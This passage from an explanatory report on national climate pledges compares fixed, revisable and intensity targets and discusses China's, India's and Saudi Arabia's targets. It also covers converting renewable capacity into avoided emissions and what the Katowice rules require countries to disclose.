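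Crespo Cuaresma told FinChannel that the three countries are "probably overstating" their forecasts to make their cuts look more effective, as an economist would expect from the incentives. The paper is more careful and says only that such incentives might exist. Its results are good evidence that the forecasts were too high, but they cannot show why.

### Fixed, revisable and independent baselines

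Governments that use baseline targets have a reasonable argument for them. A rich country with slow growth can predict its emissions in ten years fairly well, while a country still building its cities and industry cannot. Türkiye's population grew from 56.5 million in 1990 to 85.4 million in 2023, and its pledge cites rapid urbanisation and rising energy demand as reasons for using a forecast.

Suppose the invented country's emissions per unit of GDP fall by 17% as expected, but its GDP grows faster or more slowly than the 4% a year in the forecast.

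| GDP growth per year | Emissions in 2035 without new policies | Cut needed to stay at 120 Mt | Limit if the government updates the forecast and keeps the 20% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 112 Mt | None | 90 Mt |
| 4% | 150 Mt | 20% | 120 Mt |
| 6% | 200 Mt | 40% | 160 Mt |

With a fixed limit of 120 Mt, an economic boom doubles the effort required and a slump reduces it to zero. Updating the forecast keeps the effort at 20% in every case, but then nobody knows in advance how much the country will emit, and in a boom it emits 40 Mt more than the fixed limit would allow.

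But this argument supports only baselines that the government updates. If it permanently fixes the forecast at 150 Mt, a 20% cut means 120 Mt whatever happens to the economy. The target is then an absolute limit described in more flattering terms, and it offers no protection against unexpected growth. Türkiye's target for 2030 has worked like this since 2015. Fixing the baseline stops a government from raising its limit later, as Mexico did, but it also preserves any exaggeration in the original forecast.

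A revisable baseline would protect the country and everyone else equally if governments corrected it both upward and downward, but the cases here are not encouraging. Mexico raised its forecast and kept the same percentage reductions, which loosened its target. Türkiye lowered its forecast but did not apply the lower one to 2030, where it would have tightened the target.

The high forecasts may still be honest mistakes. Long-range projections are difficult, and the UN-appointed experts who reviewed Türkiye's first transparency report agreed with the government that it needed help making them. If the mistakes were honest, one would expect some countries to forecast too low. But even a clear tendency to forecast too high would not prove bad faith, because governments making forecasts around 2015 could all have failed to foresee the same events, such as the pandemic and the fall in the price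 of solar power. This explanation is weaker for Türkiye's 2035 forecast, which the government published in 2025, when it already had an inventory showing how slowly emissions had grown.

Crespo Cuaresma's remedy is an independent scientific watchdog. An outside body would have no motive to exaggerate, and could use the same source for growth and the same cut-off date for existing policies in every country. That is worth having even if the watchdog still makes mistakes. In Climate Action Tracker's *Policies and action*, for example, the projection for Türkiye's 2030 emissions, excluding forests, rose from 534–611 Mt to 587–627 Mt within a year, after the country reported higher emissions for 2024. That is a large change for a forecast only a few years ahead, although the new range is still far below the 749 Mt that Climate Action Tracker derives from Türkiye's 2030 target.

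Governments that call comparison "intrusive" are unlikely to let an international body write their forecasts, but they might more readily accept a domestic one. Several countries already have an independent office produce or check the growth forecasts behind the national budget, because finance ministers are similarly tempted to be optimistic.

A government can also limit its discretion by publishing the forecast's formula with the pledge and stating which inputs it will update. For example, it could promise to replace the assumed GDP growth with the actual figure and change nothing else. This would protect the country if its economy grew faster than forecast, without letting officials rewrite their assumptions about coal plants or forests. Permitted emissions would rise and fall in proportion to GDP, so the pledge would in effect be an intensity target.

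## Emissions-intensity targets

An intensity target, which limits emissions per unit of GDP, needs no forecast of what would happen without the pledge. The limit depends on how large the economy turns out to be, which statisticians measure anyway:

permitted emissions = base-year emissions per unit of GDP × (1 − pledged cut) × GDP in the target year

The invented country emitted 100 Mt in 2020. If we count its GDP that year as 100 units, it emitted 1 Mt per unit, and cutting that intensity by one third leaves 0.67 Mt per unit in 2035.

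| GDP growth per year | GDP in 2035 (2020 = 100) | Permitted emissions in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 156 | 104 Mt |
| 4% | 180 | 120 Mt |
| 5% | 208 | 139 Mt |

Emissions may rise in every row of the table. A target forces them to fall only if it requires intensity to drop faster than GDP grows. If GDP grows 4% a year for 15 years, intensity would have to fall by more than 44%.

### What counts as GDP and as emissions

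Only the ratio between GDP in the two years affects the emissions limit. If statisticians discover uncounted workshops and street traders and add 10% to GDP in every year, the limit stays the same. If they add 5% to GDP in 2035 and nothing to 2020, the limit rises from 120 to 126 Mt. When India adopted a new GDP series in 2015, its estimated growth for 2013–14 rose from 4.7% to 6.9%. That one year's revision would be enough to raise an intensity limit by about 2%.

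The price basis matters more. GDP in current prices includes inflation, and 3% inflation for 15 years would raise the invented country's limit from 120 to 187 Mt. Governments therefore use GDP in constant prices, but their statisticians still have to choose a price index. An index that understates inflation by half a percentage point a year would add about 9 Mt to the limit by 2035. Converting GDP into dollars does not affect a percentage cut if the same exchange rate applies to both years.

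The government must also choose whether the target covers only CO2 or all greenhouse gases. Suppose that 80 of the country's 100 Mt in 2020 were CO2 and 20 Mt were methane from cattle, and that the herd stays the same size while the economy grows by 80%. Cutting the intensity of all gases by one-third permits 120 Mt in total, including 100 Mt of CO2. Applying the same cut to CO2 alone permits only 96 Mt of CO2. The all-gas target is easier to meet here because methane per unit of GDP falls as the economy grows, even if nobody acts to reduce it. If methane grew in step with GDP, the all-gas target would be stricter.

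China's intensity target for 2030 covers only CO2, while India's covers all greenhouse gases. Their headline percentages are therefore not comparable, even though both countries measure from 2005.

### What happens when growth surprises the forecasters

If future GDP were known, a cap on total emissions and a limit on emissions per unit of GDP could be set to require the same cuts. In *Absolute versus Intensity Limits for CO2 Emission Control*, Sue Wing, Ellerman and Song start from this equivalence and work out which kind of target keeps the required cuts closer to what a country expected when growth differs from the forecast.

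They define the task as the reduction a country has to make, meaning its emissions without the pledge minus its permitted emissions. The invented country expects to emit 150 Mt without the pledge and to be permitted 120 Mt, so it plans for a reduction of 30 Mt. If GDP in 2035 is 10% above the forecast, an intensity limit rises to 132 Mt, while a fixed limit stays at 120 Mt. Under either limit, the reduction needed then depends on how strongly emissions respond to the extra growth.

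| Emissions without the pledge | Reduction needed under a fixed limit | Reduction needed under an intensity limit |
|---|---|---|
| 165 Mt (10% above forecast) | 45 Mt | 33 Mt |
| 156 Mt (4% above forecast) | 36 Mt | 24 Mt |
| 153 Mt (2% above forecast) | 33 Mt | 21 Mt |

An intensity limit keeps the task closer to the planned 30 Mt when emissions rise by 10%, and a fixed limit does so when they rise by 2%. At 4% both miss by 6 Mt. In the general version of this result, an intensity limit gives the steadier task when

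correlation × (variation in emissions ÷ variation in GDP) > ½ × (limit ÷ expected emissions without the pledge)

The correlation is between GDP and emissions without the pledge, and each variation is a standard deviation divided by the expected value. The left side is then roughly the percentage by which emissions tend to exceed their forecast when GDP exceeds its own by 1%. For the invented country, the right side is ½ × 120 ÷ 150, or 0.4, which matches the 4% response to a 10% surprise. A government could also adjust its limit for only part of the surprise. As long as GDP and emissions tend to move together, some partial adjustment always does better than a fixed limit.

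Sue Wing and colleagues tested the condition on 14 countries, using historical CO2 and GDP data to set hypothetical limits for 1980, 1990 and 1999. Of the 42 cases, 31 clearly favoured an intensity limit, 6 favoured a fixed one, and the other 5 depended on the details of the target. The case for intensity limits was strongest in developing countries. In rich countries, high energy prices in the decade after 1975 weakened the link between growth and emissions, and in some cases reversed it.

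Forecasts supported intensity limits less than historical records did. The researchers also looked at how the US Department of Energy had revised its predictions for the year 2000, and these revisions clearly favoured an intensity limit for only two of seven countries and regions. China was not one of them. The forecasters had revised its GDP far more than its emissions, so a full intensity limit would have been steadier only if it cut emissions by nearly half.

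This analysis considers only the cost of cutting emissions. Newell and Pizer (2008), in *Indexed Regulation*, also include the damage avoided, and compare each limit with the one a government would have chosen if it had known the true costs. An intensity limit does better when the variation in GDP is less than about twice the variation in that ideal limit, multiplied by the correlation between them. An example shows where the factor of two comes from. If GDP is 10% above forecast and the ideal limit is 6% higher than planned, an intensity limit is 4% too high and a fixed limit is 6% too low. If the ideal limit were only 3% higher, the fixed limit would be closer. Newell and Pizer applied the test to large emitters and found that neither form was better for all of them.

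The usual objection to intensity targets is that warming depends on total emissions, which these targets do not cap. At 5% growth, the invented country can keep its pledge and still emit 19 Mt more than it planned. Ellerman and Sue Wing, in *Absolute vs. Intensity-Based Emission Caps*, pointed to the opposite case, which critics tend to leave out. At 3% growth, the country must emit 16 Mt less than planned. This is a fair reply if forecasters err equally in both directions and governments keep to the pledge when it tightens. The second condition is more doubtful, because ministers are least willing to impose extra costs on industry during a slump.

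Another argument for intensity targets is diplomatic. A government that fears the cost of meeting a fixed limit if its economy grows unexpectedly fast may refuse the limit or insist on one so high that it requires no cuts. Economic modelling by Jotzo and Pezzey, which Sue Wing and colleagues review, suggests that countries would accept stricter targets if indexing them to GDP reduced this risk.

Intensity targets got a bad reputation partly because of one weak example. In 2002 the Bush administration proposed cutting US emissions per unit of GDP by 18% by 2012, which analysts agreed was no different from business as usual. A fixed limit can also require nothing beyond business as usual, as Russia's did under the Kyoto Protocol. The arguments about growth surprises all assume a target strict enough to change what a country does, so it is worth checking that a target is that strict before crediting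 its form with any benefit.

### China's intensity targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030

Before the Copenhagen conference in 2009, China promised to cut CO2 per unit of GDP by 40–45% between 2005 and 2020. It reported a cut of about 48%. (*China's new carbon metric leaves Germany-sized gap in its emissions* (Myllyvirta 2026) incorrectly gives 48% as the pledge.) In 2015 China promised a cut of 60–65% by 2030. According to the London School of Economics, President Xi Jinping raised this to "over 65%" in December 2020, and China included the new figure in its 2021 pledge under the Paris Agreement.

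China also sets shorter-term targets in its five-year plans. The University of Maryland's Center for Global Sustainability (2026) lists a 17% cut in CO2 intensity for 2011–2015, the first such target, and an 18% cut for each of the next two plans. These are domestic targets, but missing one makes the international target harder to reach.

| Target year | Promised cut in CO2 per unit of GDP | Measured from | Result |
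|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 40–45% | 2005 | About 48% |
| 2025 (domestic) | 18% | 2020 | 12.4% in the yearly statistics, 17.7% as later restated |
| 2030 (domestic) | 17% | 2025 | Still to come |
| 2030 | Over 65% | 2005 | Still to come |

China missed the 2025 target by a wide margin if the cut was 12.4%, and narrowly if it was 17.7%. The 12.4% figure comes from adding up the cuts that the statistics bureau announced each year. The 17.7% figure appeared in the new five-year plan in March 2026, without any announcement that the method had changed.

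Myllyvirta concluded that the measure had probably changed. The old measure counted CO2 from all fossil fuels, including those that factories use as a raw material for chemicals, but left out the CO2 that cement kilns and similar processes release from minerals. A footnote in the latest statistics indicates that the new measure includes industrial processes and excludes fuel used as a raw material. Both changes make the result look better, because cement output fell by 30% over the five years while the chemical industry grew rapidly.

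The change in scope explains only part of the revision. The original figures imply that yearly CO2 emissions grew by 1,430 Mt between 2020 and 2025, while the restated figures imply growth of 690 Mt. Myllyvirta estimated growth of 1,070 Mt under the new scope, which leaves about 380 Mt unexplained. Either the new measure omits something else, or officials are failing to record some emissions, most likely in the chemical industry. The 380 Mt gap is one analyst's estimate and depends on uncertain figures, such as how much carbon stays in plastics. Ryna Cui, a University of Maryland researcher who commented on the analysis, agreed that the new method was unclear but said limited data made the effect hard to verify.

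Adding cement to the measure is a reasonable improvement, but China set the target with one measure and reported the result with another. It had given the UN the old definition in its first transparency report in 2024. Its next report, due by the end of 2026, should explain the new one.

The restatement also makes the 2030 target easier. If CO2 intensity was 48% below the 2005 level in 2020, the restated 17.7% cut and a further 17% by 2030 would bring the total cut to almost 65%. With the original 12.4%, it would be only about 62%. On the old measure, China would have to cut intensity by around 23% in five years to reach its target, according to Carbon Brief's *China’s CO2 emissions have now been ‘flat or falling’ for 21 months*. Myllyvirta and Schäpe calculated in *China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* that if the economy grows by 4.5–5.0% a year, the 17% target lets CO2 rise by 3–6% between 2025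 and 2030, whereas without the revision it would have had to fall by 2%.

China's difficulties after 2020 also show a limit to the economic case for intensity targets. Its environment minister blamed the shortfall on the pandemic and trade tensions. During and after the pandemic, China's growth relied heavily on energy-intensive industry. An intensity target lets a country emit more when its economy grows more than expected, but not when the same amount of growth comes from chemical plants instead of restaurants.

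### China's cut from an unknown peak

For 2035, China has instead pledged to cut net greenhouse gas emissions by 7–10% from their peak, "striving to do better". Xi announced the pledge in September 2025, and China submitted it that November. It covers all greenhouse gases and the whole economy, and it is absolute in form because it doesn't depend on GDP. But when China made the pledge, nobody could say how many tonnes it allowed, because nobody knew the peak. Climate Action Tracker notes that the reference year will be whichever year China's own inventories eventually show had the highest emissions.

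A higher peak therefore makes the pledge easier to meet. If net emissions peaked at 14 Gt, the 2035 limit would be 12.6–13.0 Gt, and if they peaked at 15 Gt, it would be 13.5–14.0 Gt. China's earlier promise to peak before 2030 only partly limits how high the peak can go, because it covers CO2 but not methane or the other gases. Emissions may already have peaked. Some analysts put the CO2 peak in 2024, though others estimated a further increase in 2025. Once the peak is clearly past and China has published its inventory for the peak year, the pledge will work like any other percentage cut from a base year.

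China's domestic policy is moving the same way. The Center for Global Sustainability expects China to prioritize controlling total emissions over intensity targets once emissions have peaked. But the plan for 2026–2030 sets a numerical target only for intensity.

### India's intensity targets for 2030 and 2035

India's first pledge, in 2015, was to cut greenhouse gas emissions per unit of GDP by 33–35% between 2005 and 2030. It later reported to the UN that it had achieved a 36% cut by 2020, ten years early. In August 2022, India raised the 2030 target to 45%.

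In the pledge it submitted on 24 April 2026, India committed to cutting its emissions intensity to 47% below the 2005 level by 2035, along with goals for non-fossil power capacity and forests. The government's announcement, PMIndia's *Cabinet approves India’s Nationally Determined Contribution (2031-2035)*, presents the package as an increase in ambition. The intensity target passes the simplest test of progression, because its percentage is higher than before and its form and base year are unchanged. But meeting it would take very little. India's emissions intensity fell by about 2.9% a year from 2005 to 2020, when it was 36% below the 2005 level. Reaching 47% by 2035 requires a fall of only about 1.3% a year.

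Climate Action Tracker projects that existing policies will cut India's emissions intensity by 47–49% by 2030 and 54–60% by 2035. India would then reach its 2035 target of 47% about five years early without new measures. If its policies work as projected, India would meet the target whether its economy grew quickly or slowly, so it hardly needs the protection against unexpected growth that an intensity target offers.

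The pledge also does not name a source or series for GDP or state what growth the government expects up to 2035, though an intensity target requires this information. Climate Action Tracker adds that the International Monetary Fund has raised concerns about how India measures its GDP.

### The targets in tonnes

Analysts have to supply the missing numbers themselves to estimate the emissions these pledges allow. Climate Action Tracker publishes estimates for both countries in CO2e, excluding forests.

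| Pledge | Implied emissions | Compared with recent emissions |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2030 | 14.4 Gt | 6% below to 1% above 2024 |
| China, 2035 | 13.7 Gt | 5–10% below 2024 |
| India, 45% by 2030 | 4.8 Gt | About 24% above 2023 |
| India, 47% by 2035 | 6.3 Gt | About 64% above 2023 |

For China, the tonnages are midpoints. The percentages correspond to about 13.9–14.9 Gt in 2030 and 13.3–14.1 Gt in 2035. Climate Action Tracker made these estimates in December 2025, before China restated its CO2 intensity. Its 2035 figure also comes from China's non-fossil energy goal, not directly from the promised 7–10% cut. Down To Earth's *China’s new NDC sidesteps climate stardom* considered a peak of 15.94 Gt in 2023, and applying the 7–10% cut directly to that peak gives a higher limit of 14.3–14.8 Gt. The lower end of this range is about 1 Gt above Climate Action Tracker's, partly because the two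 calculations start from different estimates of China's current emissions.

India's limit for 2035 is well above what analysts expect it to emit. Based on Climate Action Tracker's percentages, India would emit roughly 4.9–5.5 Gt under existing policies. Climate Action Tracker estimates that India would emit 5.2–5.8 Gt if it met only its power-capacity goal, which depends on foreign support.

The 6.3 Gt figure also depends heavily on assumed GDP growth. If India's GDP grew by one percentage point a year less than the analysts assumed from 2023 to 2035, the same 47% target would permit about 5.6 Gt. Any global total that includes India's pledge therefore depends on a forecast of India's GDP.

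## Policy-only pledges and targets in other units

A government can also pledge to pass a law or build solar farms. Anyone can check whether it kept that pledge without having to forecast GDP or emissions. A forecast is needed only to estimate how many tonnes of emissions the pledge saves.

### Laws, gigawatts and by-products

*Guidance Document of NDC Reporting* (López, González and Diez, 2024) describes a policy-only pledge as a commitment to policies and actions "without specific emission targets". Egypt's first pledge, from 2015, for example, promised to phase out energy subsidies within three to five years and to use energy more efficiently, but set no limit on emissions. Such pledges have become rare. In the UNFCCC's 2024 count, only 6% of Parties, or about a dozen, had no numerical target of any kind.

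A non-greenhouse-gas target is numerical but uses a unit other than emissions, such as gigawatts of solar power, hectares of forest or the percentage of new cars that are electric. Papua New Guinea's 2016 pledge was to move to "100 percent renewable energy by 2030", according to Global Issues' *Papua New Guinea First to Finalize National Climate Plan Under Paris Agreement* (2016). Most governments now set such targets alongside an emission target. Of the 64 new pledges submitted by September 2025, 75% included renewable generation targets and 87% included a numerical target for at least one sector, according to UNFCCC's *Additional information on domestic mitigation measures*.

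Article 4.6 allows the least developed countries and small island states to submit "strategies, plans and actions", which can take any form. Nepal, then a least developed country, submitted a list of sector targets in 2020 instead of an economy-wide emission target. Some were targets in other units, such as expanding clean power from about 1,400 to 15,000 megawatts by 2030 and keeping 45% of its land under forest. Nepal also pledged a policy, under which all 753 local governments would prepare plans for adapting to climate change. About 100 Parties had strategies, plans and actions in their pledges in 2024, but only about 75 states belong to the two groups named in Article 4.6, so other countries must be using the same form.

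Countries can also pledge emission cuts that are a by-product of adapting to climate change or of making the economy less dependent on one industry. The treaty calls these cuts "mitigation co-benefits". For example, planting trees to stop soil erosion also absorbs CO2. Most Parties that report co-benefits combine them with other targets, but Saudi Arabia bases its whole pledge on them. In its first pledge, as quoted in Climate Action Tracker's *Saudi Arabia*, it sought "mitigation co-benefits ambitions of up to 130 million tons" a year by 2030. "Up to" sets a maximum, so a cut of 10 Mt would also have fit the wording. Saudi Arabia later raised the figure to 278 Mt, and its newest pledge is for 335 Mt a year by 2040.

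### Checking whether a country delivered

| Pledge | What would confirm it | What its effect on emissions depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt: end energy subsidies | The state budget and fuel prices | How much fuel people would have bought at the old prices |
| Papua New Guinea: 100% renewable energy | Energy statistics | Which fuels the country would otherwise have burned |
| Nepal: keep 45% of land under forest | Satellite images and forest surveys | How much forest people would otherwise have cleared |
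| Saudi Arabia: 335 Mt of cuts | Emissions and the forecast behind the pledge | The same forecast |

The right-hand column describes what would have happened without the pledge, which nobody can observe. The middle column can mostly be checked against public records. Egypt, for instance, was still raising fuel prices to reduce its subsidies in 2025, ten years after it promised to end them within five. We can tell that it missed its deadline without using an emissions model.

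Even a target based on a simple count has to define what is counted. The Kingdom of Saudi Arabia's *Second Nationally Determined Contribution* (2025) reports that the country has tendered 57.5 gigawatts (GW) of renewable capacity, but only 12.3 GW of this is connected to the grid. A target for tendered capacity would be much easier to meet than one for working power stations. India pledged in 2022 that non-fossil sources would make up about half of its power capacity by 2030. It reached that share in 2025, but those sources still produced only about a quarter of its electricity because solar panels run for far fewer hours than coal plants.

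Outsiders cannot check Saudi Arabia's 335 Mt in the same way. The government measures the cut against a "dynamic baseline" that mixes two possible futures, one in which the country exports most of its oil and gas and one in which it uses more of them in its own industries, which raises its domestic emissions. As before, the government has not published the emissions in either future or how much weight it gives to each. It calls the new figure a 20.5% progression, which is the increase from 278 to 335 Mt. If the forecast for 2040 is more than 57 Mt above the one for 2030, the new pledge allows higher emissions than the old one. CGS's *2035 NDC Assessment Saudi Arabia* (2026) called the level of ambition "highly uncertain".

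Saudi Arabia also states part of its pledge in other units, including about 4 million hectares of land to plant or restore, without saying how many tonnes these represent. Based on earlier government announcements, Climate Action Tracker assumed that land could provide around 200 of the 335 Mt. Each of the 4 million hectares would then have to absorb 50 tonnes of CO2 a year, roughly as much as the fastest-growing tropical plantations and far more than trees in a desert would. Either the government is counting on much more land or the tonnage is unrealistic. Largely because of this uncertainty, Climate Action Tracker's estimate of Saudi emissions in 2035, excluding land use, ranges from 630 to 854 Mt, or from 13% below to 18% above the 2019 level.

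### Converting gigawatts into tonnes

The conversion for renewable power needs three numbers:

tonnes avoided per year = capacity × hours of full output × emissions per unit of displaced power

Suppose the invented country promises 10 GW of solar power by 2035. In a year, its panels produce as much as they would in 1,750 hours at full output (about 20% of all hours), or 17.5 million megawatt-hours (MWh). A coal plant emits about 1 tonne of CO2 per MWh and a gas plant about 0.4.

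| What the solar power displaces | Emissions avoided at home |
|---|---|
| Coal power | 17.5 Mt |
| Half coal, half gas | 12.3 Mt |
| Gas power | 7.0 Mt |
| Hydropower or nuclear power | Almost none |
| A neighbour's coal power, through exports | None (17.5 Mt abroad) |

The government had planned to cut emissions by 30 Mt in total. The same solar farms would provide more than half of this if they displaced coal and less than a quarter if they displaced gas. Nepal is close to the bottom of the table because nearly all its electricity already comes from hydropower. Its new plants can cut emissions at home by replacing petrol and cooking gas. The power it sells to India mainly displaces coal there, but that reduction appears in India's inventory.

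The emissions avoided also depend on sunshine. At 1,000 hours of full output a year, typical of northern Europe, 10 GW of solar would avoid 10 Mt of coal emissions. At 2,500 hours, which panels that follow the sun can reach in a desert, it would avoid 25 Mt. Both figures assume that the grid can take all the power, which is often untrue at midday in places with a lot of solar.

People often estimate the emissions from the displaced power using the grid's average, which can be badly wrong. If half the country's electricity comes from hydropower and half from coal, the average is 0.5 tonnes per MWh, and the solar farms seem to save 8.8 Mt a year. But if grid operators keep the dams running and turn down the coal plants, the real saving is 17.5 Mt. New solar farms may also stop companies from building other power stations. The Clean Development Mechanism, the Kyoto Protocol's carbon credit scheme,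 therefore combined the emissions rate of the plants that would run less with that of the kind companies had recently been building. For wind and solar projects, it normally gave the first 75% weight and the second 25%. If the first were coal and the second gas, the combined rate would be 0.85 tonnes per MWh, and the solar farms would save 14.9 Mt a year.

Estimates for past years need the same assumptions, though with better data. The European Commission's *Climate Action Progress Report 2026* (2026) estimates that wind and solar plants added since 2021 displaced 14 billion cubic metres of gas in 2025. Burning that much gas in efficient power stations would generate roughly 70 million MWh and release about 28 Mt of CO2. If the wind and solar plants had displaced that much coal power instead, they would have avoided about 70 Mt.

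The pledge may cut emissions by much less than the solar farms do. Solar power is now cheap enough that companies build a lot of it without a pledge. If they would have built 7 of the 10 GW anyway, the pledge added only 3 GW, which saves about 5 Mt even if all of it displaces coal. A government that reports 17.5 Mt is reporting the savings from all 10 GW, which readers may mistake for the effect of its policy.

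Targets in other units each need their own conversion to emissions. Cabo Verde aims to replace imported fluorinated gases, used mainly for cooling, with less harmful substances, "reaching 80% by 2030", according to the CCAC, a coalition that works on short-lived pollutants. The emissions avoided depend on which gases the country would have imported, since some warm the planet thousands of times more per tonne than CO2. For an electric car target, they depend on whether the target counts new sales or all cars on the road, how far people drive and how the country generates its electricity.

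### When two policies claim the same cut

Suppose that without new policies the invented country's coal plants would generate 35 million MWh in 2035 and emit 35 Mt. The government is considering two policies, the solar programme and a carbon tax high enough to make power companies switch from coal to gas.

| Policies | Emissions from these power stations | Cut |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 35 Mt | – |
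| Solar programme only | 17.5 Mt | 17.5 Mt |
| Carbon tax only | 14 Mt | 21 Mt |
| Both | 7 Mt | 28 Mt |

If the energy ministry claims 17.5 Mt for its solar farms and the finance ministry claims 21 Mt for its tax, the total is 38.5 Mt, more than the power stations would have emitted without either policy. The real cut is 28 Mt, because the tax has already replaced coal with gas and each unit of solar power therefore displaces a cleaner fuel.

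There is no single correct way to divide the 28 Mt between the two policies. If the solar programme gets credit first, it saves 17.5 Mt and the tax saves the remaining 10.5 Mt. If the tax gets credit first, it saves 21 Mt and solar saves only 7 Mt. But the total is the same either way, and an analyst can estimate it by comparing a future with both policies to one with neither. Türkiye could therefore have estimated the effect of its policies as a package, even though they overlap.

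Bangladesh gives a joint figure of this sort for its 2035 energy measures, which include solar and wind power, lower transmission losses, more efficient industry and 348 km of electrified railway. Together they should save 69.84 Mt, according to a summary by SEI, an environmental research institute. A joint figure avoids the need to divide the credit among the measures, but if the country saves only 50 Mt, the figure won't show which measure fell short.

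The savings from two policies can also overlap completely. Under an emissions trading system with a fixed cap, companies need a permit for each tonne they emit. Solar farms leave power companies with spare permits, which they can sell to factories that then emit more. Total emissions stay at the cap unless the government also withdraws permits. Other policies strengthen each other. For example, a new power line to a sunny region may cut emissions only slightly by itself but allow solar farms there to sell all their output.

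### Estimating what a policy achieves

The best-known general method is the *Policy and Action Standard* (2014), which the World Resources Institute published as part of its Greenhouse Gas Protocol. An analyst first traces how a policy is expected to change behaviour and emissions, including unintended effects. A fuel tax, for example, might lead people to drive less, buy smaller cars or cross the border to fill up. The analyst then decides which effects are large enough to count, estimates emissions with and without the policy, and reports the uncertainty. The standard recommends assessing strongly interacting policies together.

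Governments don't have to use this standard. In the Katowice rules, the UNFCCC asks them to describe how they track the progress of their policies, but prescribes no method. EU governments have plenty of statisticians and report on their policies every two years, yet the European Environment Agency has repeatedly found that many measures have no estimated savings. Estimates of what a policy has already achieved are particularly scarce, partly because a ministry needs a forecast of savings to get a programme approved but has little to gain from finding out later that the forecast was too high.

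In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024) examined about 1,500 policies that 41 countries adopted between 1998 and 2022. They searched each country's emissions for sudden drops that similar countries did not share, then checked which policies came shortly before. They found 63 large reductions, most of which followed a combination of policies. The method would miss a law that reduces emissions slowly over 20 years, so the remaining policies may still have reduced emissions. But the results suggest that the number of laws in a pledge is a poor guide to how far emissions will fall.

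### Promising actions or promising results

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *What Makes Greenhouse Sense?* (2002) that governments should commit to actions instead of results. He pointed to NATO, whose members promised troops and equipment rather than a measured amount of deterrence. A government can decide to tax coal, but its emissions also depend on the weather, fuel prices and economic growth. The pandemic reduced emissions almost everywhere in 2020, and governments deserve no credit for that. Results also take a long time to judge. A country that pledges in 2025 to cut its 2035 emissions won't have the inventory to show whether it succeeded until about 2037, when most of the ministers who made the pledge will have left office. If it pledges a carbon tax by 2027, anyone can check in 2027 whether the tax is in place.

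The case against policy-only pledges is that governments can list actions they had already planned or that achieve little. A government can keep a pledge to pass a building code even if no inspector enforces it. It can also keep every promise on its list while approving new coal plants that the list doesn't mention. Emission limits address these problems because the inventory covers the coal plants too. They also let a government change its methods. If batteries become cheaper than a planned dam, a country that pledged to limit emissions can buy the batteries instead without breaking its pledge.

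Schelling's argument is strongest when the result is poor evidence of what the government did. Türkiye, for example, can probably meet its emission limit without any new policy, so a promise to close named coal plants would reveal more about its intentions. The argument is also strong for very small countries. On an island with one diesel power station, a breakdown or a good tourist season can noticeably change the year's emissions, while solar panels are easy to count and the count is hard to misinterpret.

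Larger countries have little reason to choose between an emission target and targets for particular sectors, and most of the 64 Parties with new pledges combined the two. Having both also helps to explain why a country missed its emission target. If the invented country exceeds its 120 Mt limit and has built only 4 of its 10 GW of solar power, the government didn't do what it promised. If it exceeds the limit with all 10 GW running, the likelier explanations are that demand grew faster than expected or that the solar farms displaced something cleaner than coal.

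## What the Katowice rules require a country to explain

Outsiders often cannot work out how many tonnes a pledge allows without numbers that only the government has. India's latest pledge does not specify a GDP series, Saudi Arabia has not published the forecast behind its target, and Türkiye put off publishing most of its assumptions. In December 2018, at their conference in Katowice, the Parties adopted rules that should have prevented such gaps. Their decision, 4/CMA.1, has two annexes. Annex I lists the information a government supplies when it submits a pledge. Annex II contains the accounting guidance it follows later, when it measures whether it is keeping the pledge.

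### How far the duty binds

Many decisions of the CMA, the yearly meeting of the Parties to the Paris Agreement, do not bind governments as a treaty does. These two annexes have more force than most because Article 4 of the Agreement obliges each Party to explain and account for its pledge in line with the CMA's decisions. The wording is also stricter than in 2015, when governments agreed in Paris only that the information "may include, as appropriate" a set of items under much the same headings. Under the UNFCCC's Katowice decision, Parties "shall provide" the information in annex I, "as applicable" to their pledges.

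Including the words "as applicable" is partly common sense, since a country with an absolute target has no forecast to explain. But each government decides which items apply, and no institution can overrule its decision.

The duty also applies only from a country's second pledge onwards. For first pledges, the decision "strongly encourages" Parties to supply the information and lets them choose whether to follow the accounting guidance. When governments revised their 2015 pledges around 2020, many, including Mexico, Türkiye and Saudi Arabia, filed the new version as an update to the first pledge. The duty therefore began for them only with their pledges for 2035, about seven years after Katowice.

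### The seven headings of annex I

Four of the seven headings require different things for different forms of pledge. They would require roughly the following for each of the four wordings that the invented country could choose for its 120 Mt.

| Heading | Absolute target | Baseline target | Intensity target | Policy-only pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference point | Emissions in 2020 (100 Mt) and the data source | The forecast for 2035 (150 Mt), its source and when the government may change it | Emissions per unit of GDP in 2020 and the sources for both figures | "Other relevant information", such as a list of the coal plants |
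| Time frame | Start and end dates, and whether the target covers one year or several | The same | The same | Dates for closing the plants and adopting the building code |
| Scope | Sectors and gases covered | The same, for both the forecast and the limit | The same, for the emissions in the ratio | Sectors the policies affect |
| Assumptions and methods | Inventory methods, conversion factors and treatment of forests | Also the model and assumptions behind the forecast | Also the definition of GDP | How the government will estimate the policies' effects |

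The reference point is whatever a country measures its target against. The government has to give the figure and its source, and explain in what circumstances it may update the figure. This explanation matters most for a baseline target, which is measured against a forecast. A careful government would say that it will update the forecast only to reflect actual GDP growth. A less careful one could write that it will update the forecast when better information becomes available, which would also fill in the entry but would allow almost any change to the forecast.

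Annex I never mentions GDP. A country with an intensity target has to infer from general phrases, such as "reference indicators" and "sources of data", that it should name a GDP series. The annex gives even less indication that the country should state its expected growth rate. Without a growth forecast, nobody can convert India's pledge, a 47% cut in emissions per unit of GDP, into tonnes. Indian officials could still argue, correctly, that no forecast applies to the pledge because it is the same promise at any growth rate.

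A government with a target in gigawatts or hectares should state the capacity or forest area it starts from. For policies with no numerical starting point, a government need only provide "other relevant information", the loosest entry in the list.

To explain its time frame, a government gives the start and end dates and says whether the target covers a single year or several. Separate decisions address how long the period should be.

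Scope covers sectors, gases and "pools", the places where an ecosystem stores carbon, such as living trees, dead wood and soil. The government also has to explain anything it leaves out. Many governments have to do this. *Features and Normative Requirements for Nationally Determined Contributions*, a June 2024 paper from the US-based Center for Climate and Energy Solutions (C2ES), reports that only 44% of Parties had economy-wide targets that included all greenhouse gases. The forecast and the limit in a baseline target need the same scope. If the invented country's 150 Mt forecast leaves out forests that absorb 20 Mt a year, but the government subtracts that 20 Mt when it checks emissions against the 120 Mt limit, other sources can emit 140 Mt. The list has only one entry for scope, so readers may not notice such a mismatch unless the government also fully describes how it made the forecast.

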